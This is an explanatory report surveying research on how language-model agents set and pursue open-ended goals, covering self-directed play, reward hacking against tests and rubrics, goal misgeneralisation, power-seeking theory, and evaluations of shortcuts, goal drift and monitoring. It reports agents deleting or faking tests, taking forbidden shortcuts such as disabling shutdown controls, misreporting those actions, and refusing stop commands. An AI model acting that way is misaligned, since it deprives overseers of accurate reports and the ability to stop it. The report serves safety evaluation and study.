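One o3 agent read about ant colonies and designed a search algorithm in which simulated ants can also leave a repellent scent. It wrote a program to test it and, since it couldn't run code, found four bugs by reasoning through the program. A Gemini agent predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong, and redesigned the experiment. An Opus agent spent its cycles on whether it stayed the same thing over time and what kind of consciousness it might have. Szeider does not claim that the models are conscious and thinks training on human writing most likely explains their behavior.

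The choice of pattern depended strongly on the model. Three of the six models showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If the 18 labels had been assigned at random, any given model would have had about a 9% chance of doing so. Szeider used low randomness settings, which tend to make runs of the same model more alike, although Grok's three runs all differed at the lowest setting.

The set-up may also have encouraged the introspection. The prompt described the agent as autonomous, task-free and living in cycles, and the agent had little to work with except its memory and the operator. The same model might have turned to something else in an environment with obvious tasks, such as a kitchen full of dirty plates.

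### People and models choosing potions

Molinaro and colleagues gave people and language models a game in which each goal is a potion. The player picks one of six potions, adds ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Four of the potions need two ingredients, and the other two need four. Each player made 144 free choices and then took a surprise test on all the recipes. The 175 people got no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes. The five models each played a text version 50 times.

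| Average (%) | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54 | 53 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 35 |
| Chose a two-ingredient potion | 61 | 62 | 93 | 62 | 88 | 63 |
| Correct recipe during free choice | 40 | 70 | 87 | 7 | 68 | 26 |
| Correct recipe in the test | 64 | 99 | 22 | 16 | 19 | 17 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one easy recipe and kept brewing it. They succeeded more often than people during free choice, but people tried more potions, learned more and did much better in the test, where a player who knows one recipe in six scores 17%.

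Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeated itself, but without success. In all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list. Molinaro and colleagues count it among the models that preferred easy goals, because it chose only easy ones in its median run. Its average was close to that of people, though, so the order of the list may explain its choices better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. It repeated potions about as often as people did, showed the same mild interest in hard ones, and learned nearly every recipe. But its choices were less evenly spread than people's, and its scores varied much less from run to run. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched potions more often than people and learned little.

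Asking the models to reason step by step reduced repetition from 94% to 69% for Qwen3 but increased it from 93% to 98% for GPT-5. Telling models to behave like a student in a psychology study changed little. The newer GPT-5.4 played on a copy of the website that people had used, and it still repeated potions 84% of the time, whether or not the recipe had worked.

Molinaro and colleagues compare the repeated brewing to reward hacking, collecting reward in a way the designer didn't intend. But the game never told players to learn all six recipes. A player who treats each filled flask as a point does best by repeating an easy potion, so GPT-5 may have settled on a different reading of a vague task. The researchers also note that matching people isn't always desirable. The game offers a fixed menu of goals, so it tests how models choose goals, not whether they can invent them.

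### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave a stronger model much more to do. They put each of 13 agents alone on its own copy of a simulated island with high platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 through the coding assistant Claude Code. They received text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects.

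Each agent had 30 hours and no assigned task. A file described it as curious, easily bored and fond of learning. Every hour the system cleared the agent's working context and reset the island, but kept the agent's notes and programs. Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted.

The agents built towers, climbed, drew patterns with the cubes, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and ran experiments. One drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Another found that the 50 catches in its juggling record weren't real catches, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. The 13 histories differed widely even though they started identically.

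The researchers then gave each agent four set tasks, with an hour per task. They compared the results with those of 13 new agents that had the same model but empty notes.

| Set task | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 | more than half |
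| Height of the tallest tower | similar | similar |

The model's weights never changed, so any benefit had to come from the notes. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the notes. Throwing the rock hard enough creates extra cubes, and when they deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two while its other scores stayed the same. Six agents had also discovered that throwing a block mid-jump sends it much higher, which the designers hadn't known was possible. Without its notes on this trick, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point.

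False notes hurt the agents' performance. One agent had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Deleting this note raised its score on the tallest tower. Another agent had written that jumping was useless for climbing and marked the claim as "verified", and it never got onto a platform.

To see how much the description of a curious character mattered, the researchers ran five more agents with a much shorter system prompt that left it out. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the word "curious" wasn't responsible for the variety, but the agents still received other prompts: the message telling them to continue, and note templates with instructions to record techniques and test their guesses. The researchers had also introduced the hourly resets because agents without them became less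 active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

The comparison shows that 30 hours of self-chosen activity beat no experience. It doesn't show that choosing their own goals helped the agents, because no group spent 30 hours on assigned exercises or random ones. The set tasks also used the same island and objects, so they don't show whether the learning would carry over to another place.

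### How much depends on the model

Language models can set themselves varied goals, despite the results from the potion game and the calculator programs. The island agents did so with a newer model, a richer environment and lasting notes. In a comparison of the first ten hours on the island, a language model rated Opus 4.7 about five times as high on measures of play as the smaller Haiku 4.5, with Sonnet 4.5 in between.

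Factors besides capability also matter. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, both released in 2026, and these took up a much narrower range of activities. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. They ran in different coding assistants from the Claude agents, so the difference may come partly from the software around the model.

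Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found a similar pattern in office work. In *Read and Ignore*, they placed ten mostly small or older models in folders of records from a city budget, a hospital, a college and a waterway survey. The records contained problems that needed attention, such as pending reviews and missing data. With prompts such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 96.9% of runs, but in 80.3% of runs they reached the turn or time limit without writing a file. When explicitly asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

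A more natural instruction, to look at the files and see what needed doing, barely changed this for nine of the models, which worked on one of the problems in only 3.1% of those runs. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 87%, but it also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs. No other model wrote such a file under that instruction. With a more capable model, the builder may have to worry less about the agent doing nothing and more about it making confident mistakes.

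The environment matters too. *OpenLife* (2026) reports that self-initiated activity stayed low among language-model agents in an open online world. The paper attributes this both to the agents' limited mechanisms for sustained work and to a world that gave them almost no way to earn anything.

These studies are strong evidence that the model, the prompt and the surroundings shape an agent's goals when the objective doesn't. The island study adds good evidence that a capable agent can learn something useful in the process. None of the studies had an owner return and judge the results, so they don't show whether self-chosen goals would suit anyone but the agent's designers.

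### Does this count as curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues would not call today's language-model agents curious. They argue that such agents explore by chance. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so adding randomness or generating many answers changes which outputs appear but not what the system expects the world to do. They propose keeping the word for systems that meet four conditions, with a fifth for open-ended work:

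- The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
- The improvement lasts after the observations have left its context.
- In open-ended work, it also decides for itself what to investigate.

Suppose the dishwasher leaves spots on the glasses. One robot thinks of ten possible causes and tests them in any order. Another suspects either old detergent or a blocked spray arm, and runs a test wash that should turn out differently depending on which is the cause. It then updates its view and saves the conclusion. Both robots act and observe, but only the second chooses its test based on what it expects to learn.

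A language model's predictions do improve as observations build up in its context, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could meet the first two conditions. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions for the sake of that improvement, and that the improvement disappears with the context. Reinforcement learning does change the model's weights, but usually between tasks, too late to guide the agent's next action. They cite WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment and acts to improve them, as meeting the first four conditions. They found no system that fully meets the fifth.

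The island agents come closer than this position suggests. To test for lasting improvement, Amayuelas and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's predictions stay accurate after a reset that keeps its saved files but not after one that wipes them. Cloos and colleagues made nearly the same comparison, though they scored the agents on tasks instead of predictions. One of their agents also seemed to act in order to learn. It guessed that a thrown block inherits the thrower's speed, predicted that a block thrown while the agent was falling would therefore rise less, and tested the prediction.

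Nobody has run the stricter test of whether an agent picks the more informative of two equally useful actions and stops doing so when its learning signal is removed. Amayuelas and colleagues say that the right verdict for systems whose inner workings are hidden is "not demonstrated" until they are tested. That is weaker than their headline claim that current agents don't explore curiously, and it seems fairer.

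For someone building a household robot, the tests are more useful than the label because they can distinguish an agent that learns from one that only varies its output. But passing them all wouldn't give the agent any information about what its owner wanted. If several goals fit its objective equally well, it would choose the one from which it learned the most, which might be working out how to open the cellar lock.

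### Asking the owner

The simplest remedy is to ask. In the worked example, if the robot considers the three readings equally likely, its best plan has an expected score of 6.3 points. Asking first lets it pick the right plan and score 9, a gain of 2.7. If it is already 90% sure that the owner means tidiness, with 5% on each of the other readings, plan A has an expected score of 8.45 and asking adds only 0.55. If bothering the owner is as bad as losing one point, the robot should ask in the first case but not in the second.

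Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. They removed one piece of information from each task and gave it back after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent succeeded at least once in three tries on a benchmark of short tool-using tasks.

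| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Learning the goal early nearly doubled success, but learning it after 70% of the work didn't help. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the finished work depended on the missing information, since an answer can't undo actions the agent has already taken. Information about a missing rule stayed useful for longer. On a software repair benchmark, learning a rule after 90% of the work still gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for never learning it.

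Models ask clarifying questions too late, if at all. When Gulati and colleagues let them ask questions during simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that training on human ratings of single replies discourages questions because it rewards answers that look good immediately. The builder also has to give the agent a way to ask. In 32.4% of Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, the agent stated in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, but it had no tool for contacting anyone.

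These experiments removed an existing answer and then supplied it perfectly, but an owner who says "nicer" may not have decided what it means. A question with concrete options, such as "Shall I clear the shelves or fix the tap?", is probably easier to answer than "What do you mean by nicer?"

### Writing a rubric that someone can check

A rubric replaces the vague instruction with a list of checks. The owner might agree that "nicer" means no dripping taps, a clear hall floor, and every lamp working. The manager can then use those checks as a reward to rank its plans. Language models now score answers against rubrics to provide training rewards in medicine, science and other areas where answers have no single correct form, according to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

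The agent may satisfy the checks without doing what the checks were meant to ensure. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites models that learned to write long assessments of their own work to fool the grader, and notes that a fixed rubric can become outdated as the agent changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary, which passes a check for good organisation whatever the answer contains. When Kozachek and Srivastava's agents were asked to summarise the files, only half of the runs read the records, so a check that a summary existed would have passed many summaries that weren't based on them.

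A rising total score can also hide a decline in one quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubric scores into separate qualities and found that some fell steadily while the total rose. Suppose the robot scores 6 out of 10 each for tidiness, repairs and leaving things where the family can find them. After training, the scores are 10, 9 and 2. The total has risen from 18 to 21, but the family has more trouble finding things.

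Some methods partly fix this problem. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of the checks at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one check isn't always rewarded. It also uses a stronger judge to grade the same answers and reveal gaming. Xia and colleagues compare the model's answers with one another on each quality separately, which gave steadier improvement in tests on chat, science and medicine. But dropping checks can't supply one that the owner forgot, so the owner should still inspect the house as well as read the score.

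### Learning from preferences

People often find it easier to choose between two results than to write down what they want. The robot could show the owner pictures of the house after each plan. If the owner prefers C to A, that rules out tidiness, which ranks A first. If the owner then prefers A to B, that rules out homeliness, leaving only repair. Two comparisons are enough here because the example has only three readings and the owner answers consistently.

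Given many comparisons, a network can learn a reward from the owner's choices, and the manager can train on that reward. MaestroMotif's network learned from a language model's choices in the same way. The learned reward is again a stand-in for what the owner wants. *Rubric Dropout* cites earlier work showing that an agent that optimises hard against a learned reward ends up exploiting the reward's errors. For instance, the robot might discover that bright lighting makes any room look nicer in a picture.

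Preferences and rubrics can correct each other. Xia and colleagues use people's or models' overall preferences to find qualities that a rubric leaves out. If the owner keeps rejecting the house with the higher score, the rubric is missing something, and the rejected cases help show what. In their tests, adding the missing qualities generally gave better answers than training on a single reward or on the sum of several rewards.

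Comparisons don't settle disagreements within a family, and a reward that averages everyone's choices may produce a house that nobody likes.

### Staying uncertain about the objective

A robot that settles on one reading stops looking for evidence against it. The alternative is to keep a probability for each reading and update it as the owner acts. Researchers study this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here a_H and a_R are the person's action and the robot's, and θ is the goal, which only the person knows. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot updates its belief b after each action by the person, following Bayes' rule:

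new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ)

Suppose the robot starts with equal belief in the three readings and then sees the owner hang a family photo. It estimates that the owner would do this with probability 0.3 if tidiness mattered most, 0.6 for homeliness and 0.1 for repair. Its beliefs become 30%, 60% and 10%. Plan B is now worth 6.9 points, compared with 5.4 for C and 4.9 for A, so the robot switches from repairs to flowers without asking the owner. The result depends on those three estimates. If the owner hung the photo only to cover a crack in the plaster, the robot was wrong to take it as evidence for homeliness.

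Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to let people stop it. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by allowing this. Suppose an uncertain robot has a plan with a 60% chance of gaining its owner 4 points and a 40% chance of losing them 6. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0 on average. If the owner can see which case it is and stops the plan when it is bad, the average rises to 2.4. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the general result that a robot can have good reason to preserve the off-switch if it is unsure of a person's wishes and treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence about those wishes.

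Exact solutions are very hard to compute because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *AssistanceZero* shows that approximate solutions are possible in a fairly complex setting, a world based on Minecraft where an assistant helps a person build a structure without being told what the structure is.

That test still has a definite answer, since the person has a particular building in mind. The method assumes that the person knows the goal and that the robot's list of possible goals includes it. With "make the house nicer", either assumption could fail. An owner may not know that they dislike cleared shelves until they see them. A robot that considers only tidiness, homeliness and repair cannot infer that the owner wanted a quieter house.

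### Reviewing the goals on a schedule

An owner who can't say in advance what "nicer" means can still react to what the robot has done. So in scheduled review, the robot stops at set times, shows its recent and planned sub-goals, and takes corrections.

None of the studies here tests a review schedule directly, but several are relevant to designing one. When Nachkov and colleagues occasionally asked their agent for more novel tasks, it adjusted its tasks sensibly in the next run but didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off. The robot's system should therefore store the owner's corrections automatically and load them whenever the robot picks a new goal.

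The results on missing goals suggest holding the first review very early, but it's risky to convert them into a schedule. Most of the benefit came from information supplied when 10% of the work was done, and the benchmark's tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so that point came after the first or second action. For a robot with a month to fill, the closest equivalent may be to show the owner its first few sub-goals before starting on any of them, rather than waiting until day three.

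A later review should cover the robot's notes as well as its goals. The island agent "verified" that jumping was useless and later, based on that claim, advised itself not to waste time on climbing. An owner who read "the dishwasher door doesn't open" in the robot's notes could correct the mistake in a minute.

The robot also needs something to do between reviews. A reasonable default is the policy in *GenericAgent*, which allows only work that the user can undo. The robot could clear one shelf into a labelled box and fix the tap, but it should leave the old sofa in place until someone agrees that the house would be nicer without it.

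## Checking that sub-goals still serve the purpose

A robot may reach every sub-goal on its list without giving its owner what they wanted. The repair depends on whether the cause is the reward the worker learned from, the objective the manager pursued, a coincidence in the training data, or a sub-goal that nobody cancelled.

### When a reward misses the point

Suppose the manager wants the plates in the dishwasher rack, but the worker earns its reward as soon as the camera detects an empty table. The worker can earn it fastest by pushing the plates onto the floor. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, retells a real case. Researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick. The system learned to turn the red brick on its end and let go. A manager that had asked for a stack would have received a report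 of success even though the bricks weren't stacked. Reward hiding doesn't prevent this, because it assumes that the reward correctly measures whether the worker carried out the command.

The manager's objective can also be faulty. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had language models act as administrators of a Linux computer and used automated tests for each task as a proxy for working software. After 15 turns of failing to set up a git server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini couldn't compile the database program SQLite, so it read the tests and wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. Reading the tests and imitating the output are effective sub-goals for passing tests, so a worker that was better at carrying out sub-goals would only have cheated more reliably.

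### When training teaches the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and earns points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, so the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals.

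This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The agents that cheated on the Linux tests were trying to get a high score, whereas the CoinRun agent did badly on the reward it was trained on.

Langosco and colleagues also wanted to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They compared the probability of a path for an agent pursuing some reward (p_agt) with its probability for a policy with no particular goal (p_dev). A policy misgeneralises if it earns a low reward in the new setting and p_agt > p_dev. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old position was goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got lost. The calculation is impractical in complex environments.

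A success rate alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, it kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region. There is no standard amount of variety, and the builder has to guess which features coincide in training.

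Sub-goals are especially easy to mistake for the purpose. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests. Rewards for sub-goals are frequent by design, so a hierarchical agent may also learn to put a sub-goal ahead of the purpose.

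### When a sub-goal outlives its reason

Suppose the robot clears the furniture from the hall for a party, and the party is then cancelled. A turn limit would end a sub-goal that no longer serves its purpose, but it wouldn't make the robot put the furniture back.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied whether language models managing a simulated investment fund would return to their original purpose after pursuing a sub-goal. The purpose was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund, but the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to sell its high-emission stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched almost completely to buying low-emission stocks but kept many of the high-emission stocks it already held, and it kept more when the profit phase had lasted longer. Across the four models tested, failures to sell were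 consistently larger than failures to buy correctly, so a review of only the agent's new purchases would have missed most of the fault.

### Why different goals may favour the same means

A sub-goal might also survive a change of purpose because it is useful for almost any purpose. A robot that washes dishes and a robot that waters plants both need a charged battery, and neither can work when switched off. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with very different final goals would therefore tend to seek the same things, an idea called instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists self-preservation, resources, information, and keeping one's final goals unchanged among the usual candidates.

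The argument is stronger when the objective is open-ended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to a robot fetching coffee only until the coffee arrives. For a robot told to "make the house nicer", survival stays useful indefinitely because the task has no end point.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put part of the argument in mathematical form. Suppose a robot can either be switched off for good or stay on and settle in the kitchen, the hall or the study. Its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it ends in, and they are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being off has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders, so the best policy in the other 18 is to stay on. With ten rooms instead of three, staying on is best in 10 out of every 11 orders.

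They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over possible reward functions, V*(s) is the best achievable return from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. If the robot can stay in its current room or move to either of two others and stay there, its current room has a power of 3/4.

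The theorem behind the shutdown example needs several conditions:

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states, and the agent's policy is optimal for its reward.
- The agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. A similar result holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry between the agent's options.
- The larger set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one, once the states are relabelled. The other outcomes worth considering share no states with either set.

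It follows that, of all the ways to reshuffle a given reward among the states, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that the agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

### Objections to the argument

Trained systems don't have optimal policies and rarely observe the complete state of the world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits but expect their main conclusions to carry over. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites later work that extends the results to some suboptimal policies and to agents with learned goals. A harder problem is that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random, as Turner and colleagues also note. A count of all possible rewards doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce.

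Thorstad argues that an agent acts on its own reward, regardless of what most rearrangements of that reward would favour. He also distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he has other values.

In his cleverest objection, he replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the example with three rooms, replacing the off state with 100 such states would make Dreamland the best choice in 100 of 103 cases. If the theorem predicts behaviour, builders can easily make agents retire by adding a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, counting states is a poor guide to whether it would avoid shutdown.

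Tarsney defends a limited version of the argument. He drops the assumptions about rewards at each step and shows that power is still useful for most randomly drawn goals. However, we can't rank many real options by power unless we know the agent's goals. For example, whether the garage key or the cellar key gives the robot more power may depend on its goal. Tarsney expects the argument to give better predictions about agents with a good chance of near-total power. For a household robot, the argument is a good reason to test for these sub-goals, but it is little help in predicting how often they will appear.

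### Do language-model agents take forbidden shortcuts?

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentioned. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. It could reduce its usage and request more money, or take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls.

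Agents took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers changed one condition at a time and ran each version 210 times.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rule is vague | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
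| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The drop from 8.1% to 0.5% is good evidence that usefulness matters, since the shortcut was permitted in both versions. This also means that 18 of the 86 cases broke no rule. Urgent wording had no effect, but a blocked procedure did. An agent could then finish only by breaking the rule, and most left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Most of the agents that took a shortcut had tried the official procedure first.

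Azarm and colleagues looked for agents that gained more access or resources than a task needed, evaded oversight or resisted being stopped. They confirmed 40 cases in 2,800 tasks, and the corrected rates for the seven models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started later tasks on its list without being asked, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. When the prompt told the same model to acquire privileges and persist despite stop signals, the judge flagged every run, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to the judge missing obvious cases.

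Some agents were also told that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of the tests. This didn't increase power-seeking overall, since the judge flagged 1% of tasks with the threat alone and 2% without it. The threat did lead Claude Opus 4.6 to repair earlier tasks more often, and the model openly gave the threshold as its reason.

Azarm and colleagues counted responses to stop orders separately. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of security alerts telling it to abandon its task, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The alerts carried the correct code, but they arrived as ordinary user messages, and Opus argued that an attacker could have stolen the code. The models had some reason to doubt the alerts, so the refusals aren't clear evidence of a wish to keep running. They still show that a stop command can fail if the agent has to decide whether the command is genuine.

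*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when told the scenario was a game. The four other models in that comparison never attacked. The percentages are consistent with as few as six trials per condition.

The two larger evaluations used well-defined tasks, so they show more about how agents respond to obstacles than about what they do with open-ended objectives. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) includes a broader objective, to ensure "maximum positive impact on climate action", but its judge scores a model's written response, which may differ from what the model would do with real tools.

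### Do agents drift from an assigned goal?

In the investment simulation, Arike and colleagues also sent agents news and emails that argued for a competing goal. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding that profit was the "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. The emails were most effective when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, so this test encouraged drift quite strongly.

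Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and measured drift as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If an agent has 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.3. Over 30 simulated quarters of pressure, drift stayed near zero for every model except the older GPT-4o mini. But when newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the stock-trading experiments.

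After a long temporary phase run by GPT-4o mini, most models identified that the real goal was now profit and bought the right new stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. However, unclear instructions caused part of the measured drift. GPT-5 mini improved greatly when the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings.

Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own past actions. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense increased later drift, while filler text of the same length had much less effect. A builder who uses a cheap model for routine work and a stronger one for difficult stages should therefore check how the cheap model's history affects the stronger model.

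### What an overseer can see

Klissarov and colleagues argue that a hierarchy can help people supervise an agent, because a sub-goal such as "reach the stairs" is easier to understand and correct than a list of joint forces. They add that not every hierarchical method produces readable behaviour. A person can object to the sub-goal "take credits from another team" before the agent acts on it, but would first have to decode a sub-goal expressed as eight numbers.

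Readable sub-goals can still be misleading. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the shutdown controls, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. These reports would have misled an overseer who trusted them, though they don't prove that the models intended to deceive. In Arike and colleagues' tests, models that drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal when asked. Menon and colleagues' agents, however, often named the right goal while holding stocks that didn't fit it.

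Another approach is to look for the sub-goal inside the model. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model lists of two to four operations to program in order. They found that the combined output of 122 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, represents the next operation. When they fed that output back into the model, it described the operation in words. The description was right about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and over 90% of the time three tokens (word fragments) before the operation began.

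To test whether this signal drives behaviour, the researchers then changed what a broader set of 250 heads read from the task description, and the model switched to the substituted operation about 94% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, and it suggests that the model keeps rereading its instructions instead of carrying a fixed goal forward.

The method isn't yet a dependable monitor. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 122 heads from reading the task, the model still mostly succeeded through other routes, so a monitor that watches only those heads could miss something. Outside programming, the descriptions identified the rule behind a set of examples only 36% of the time on average. In ordinary conversation, they didn't always match what the model then wrote.

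An agent's value estimates can mislead as well. Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The value network gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the agent kept going through it every time. Someone relying on those estimates would therefore have misidentified the agent's goal.

### Checks to run

1. Change the purpose and see whether the sub-goals change. Menon and colleagues did this by rewriting the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason first. The household robot should replace "clear the shelves" if the owner now wants a homely room. As a control, reword the purpose without changing its meaning. The sub-goals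 should then stay much the same.
2. Remove the reason for one sub-goal halfway through. If the party is off, the robot should stop clearing the hall and put back what it moved. Inspect the hall as well as the next sub-goal on the list.
3. Separate things that always went together in training. Move the dishwasher to the other side of the sink, and compare the robot's success with that of a robot that can't detect the dishwasher.
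4. Judge the result by a measure that neither level trains on and that the agent can't edit. For the plates, someone should open the dishwasher.
5. Block the approved route and leave a forbidden one open. Then repeat the test with a way to report the problem. In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck.
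6. Send a stop command in the middle of a task, through the channel that the owner will really use. The robot should stop without having to judge whether the message is genuine, so the command needs a control outside the language model.
7. Edit a stated sub-goal and watch what the agent does. If the manager's log says "water the plants" instead of "wipe the table" and the robot still wipes the table, the log isn't controlling the robot, and the owner shouldn't rely on it for oversight.
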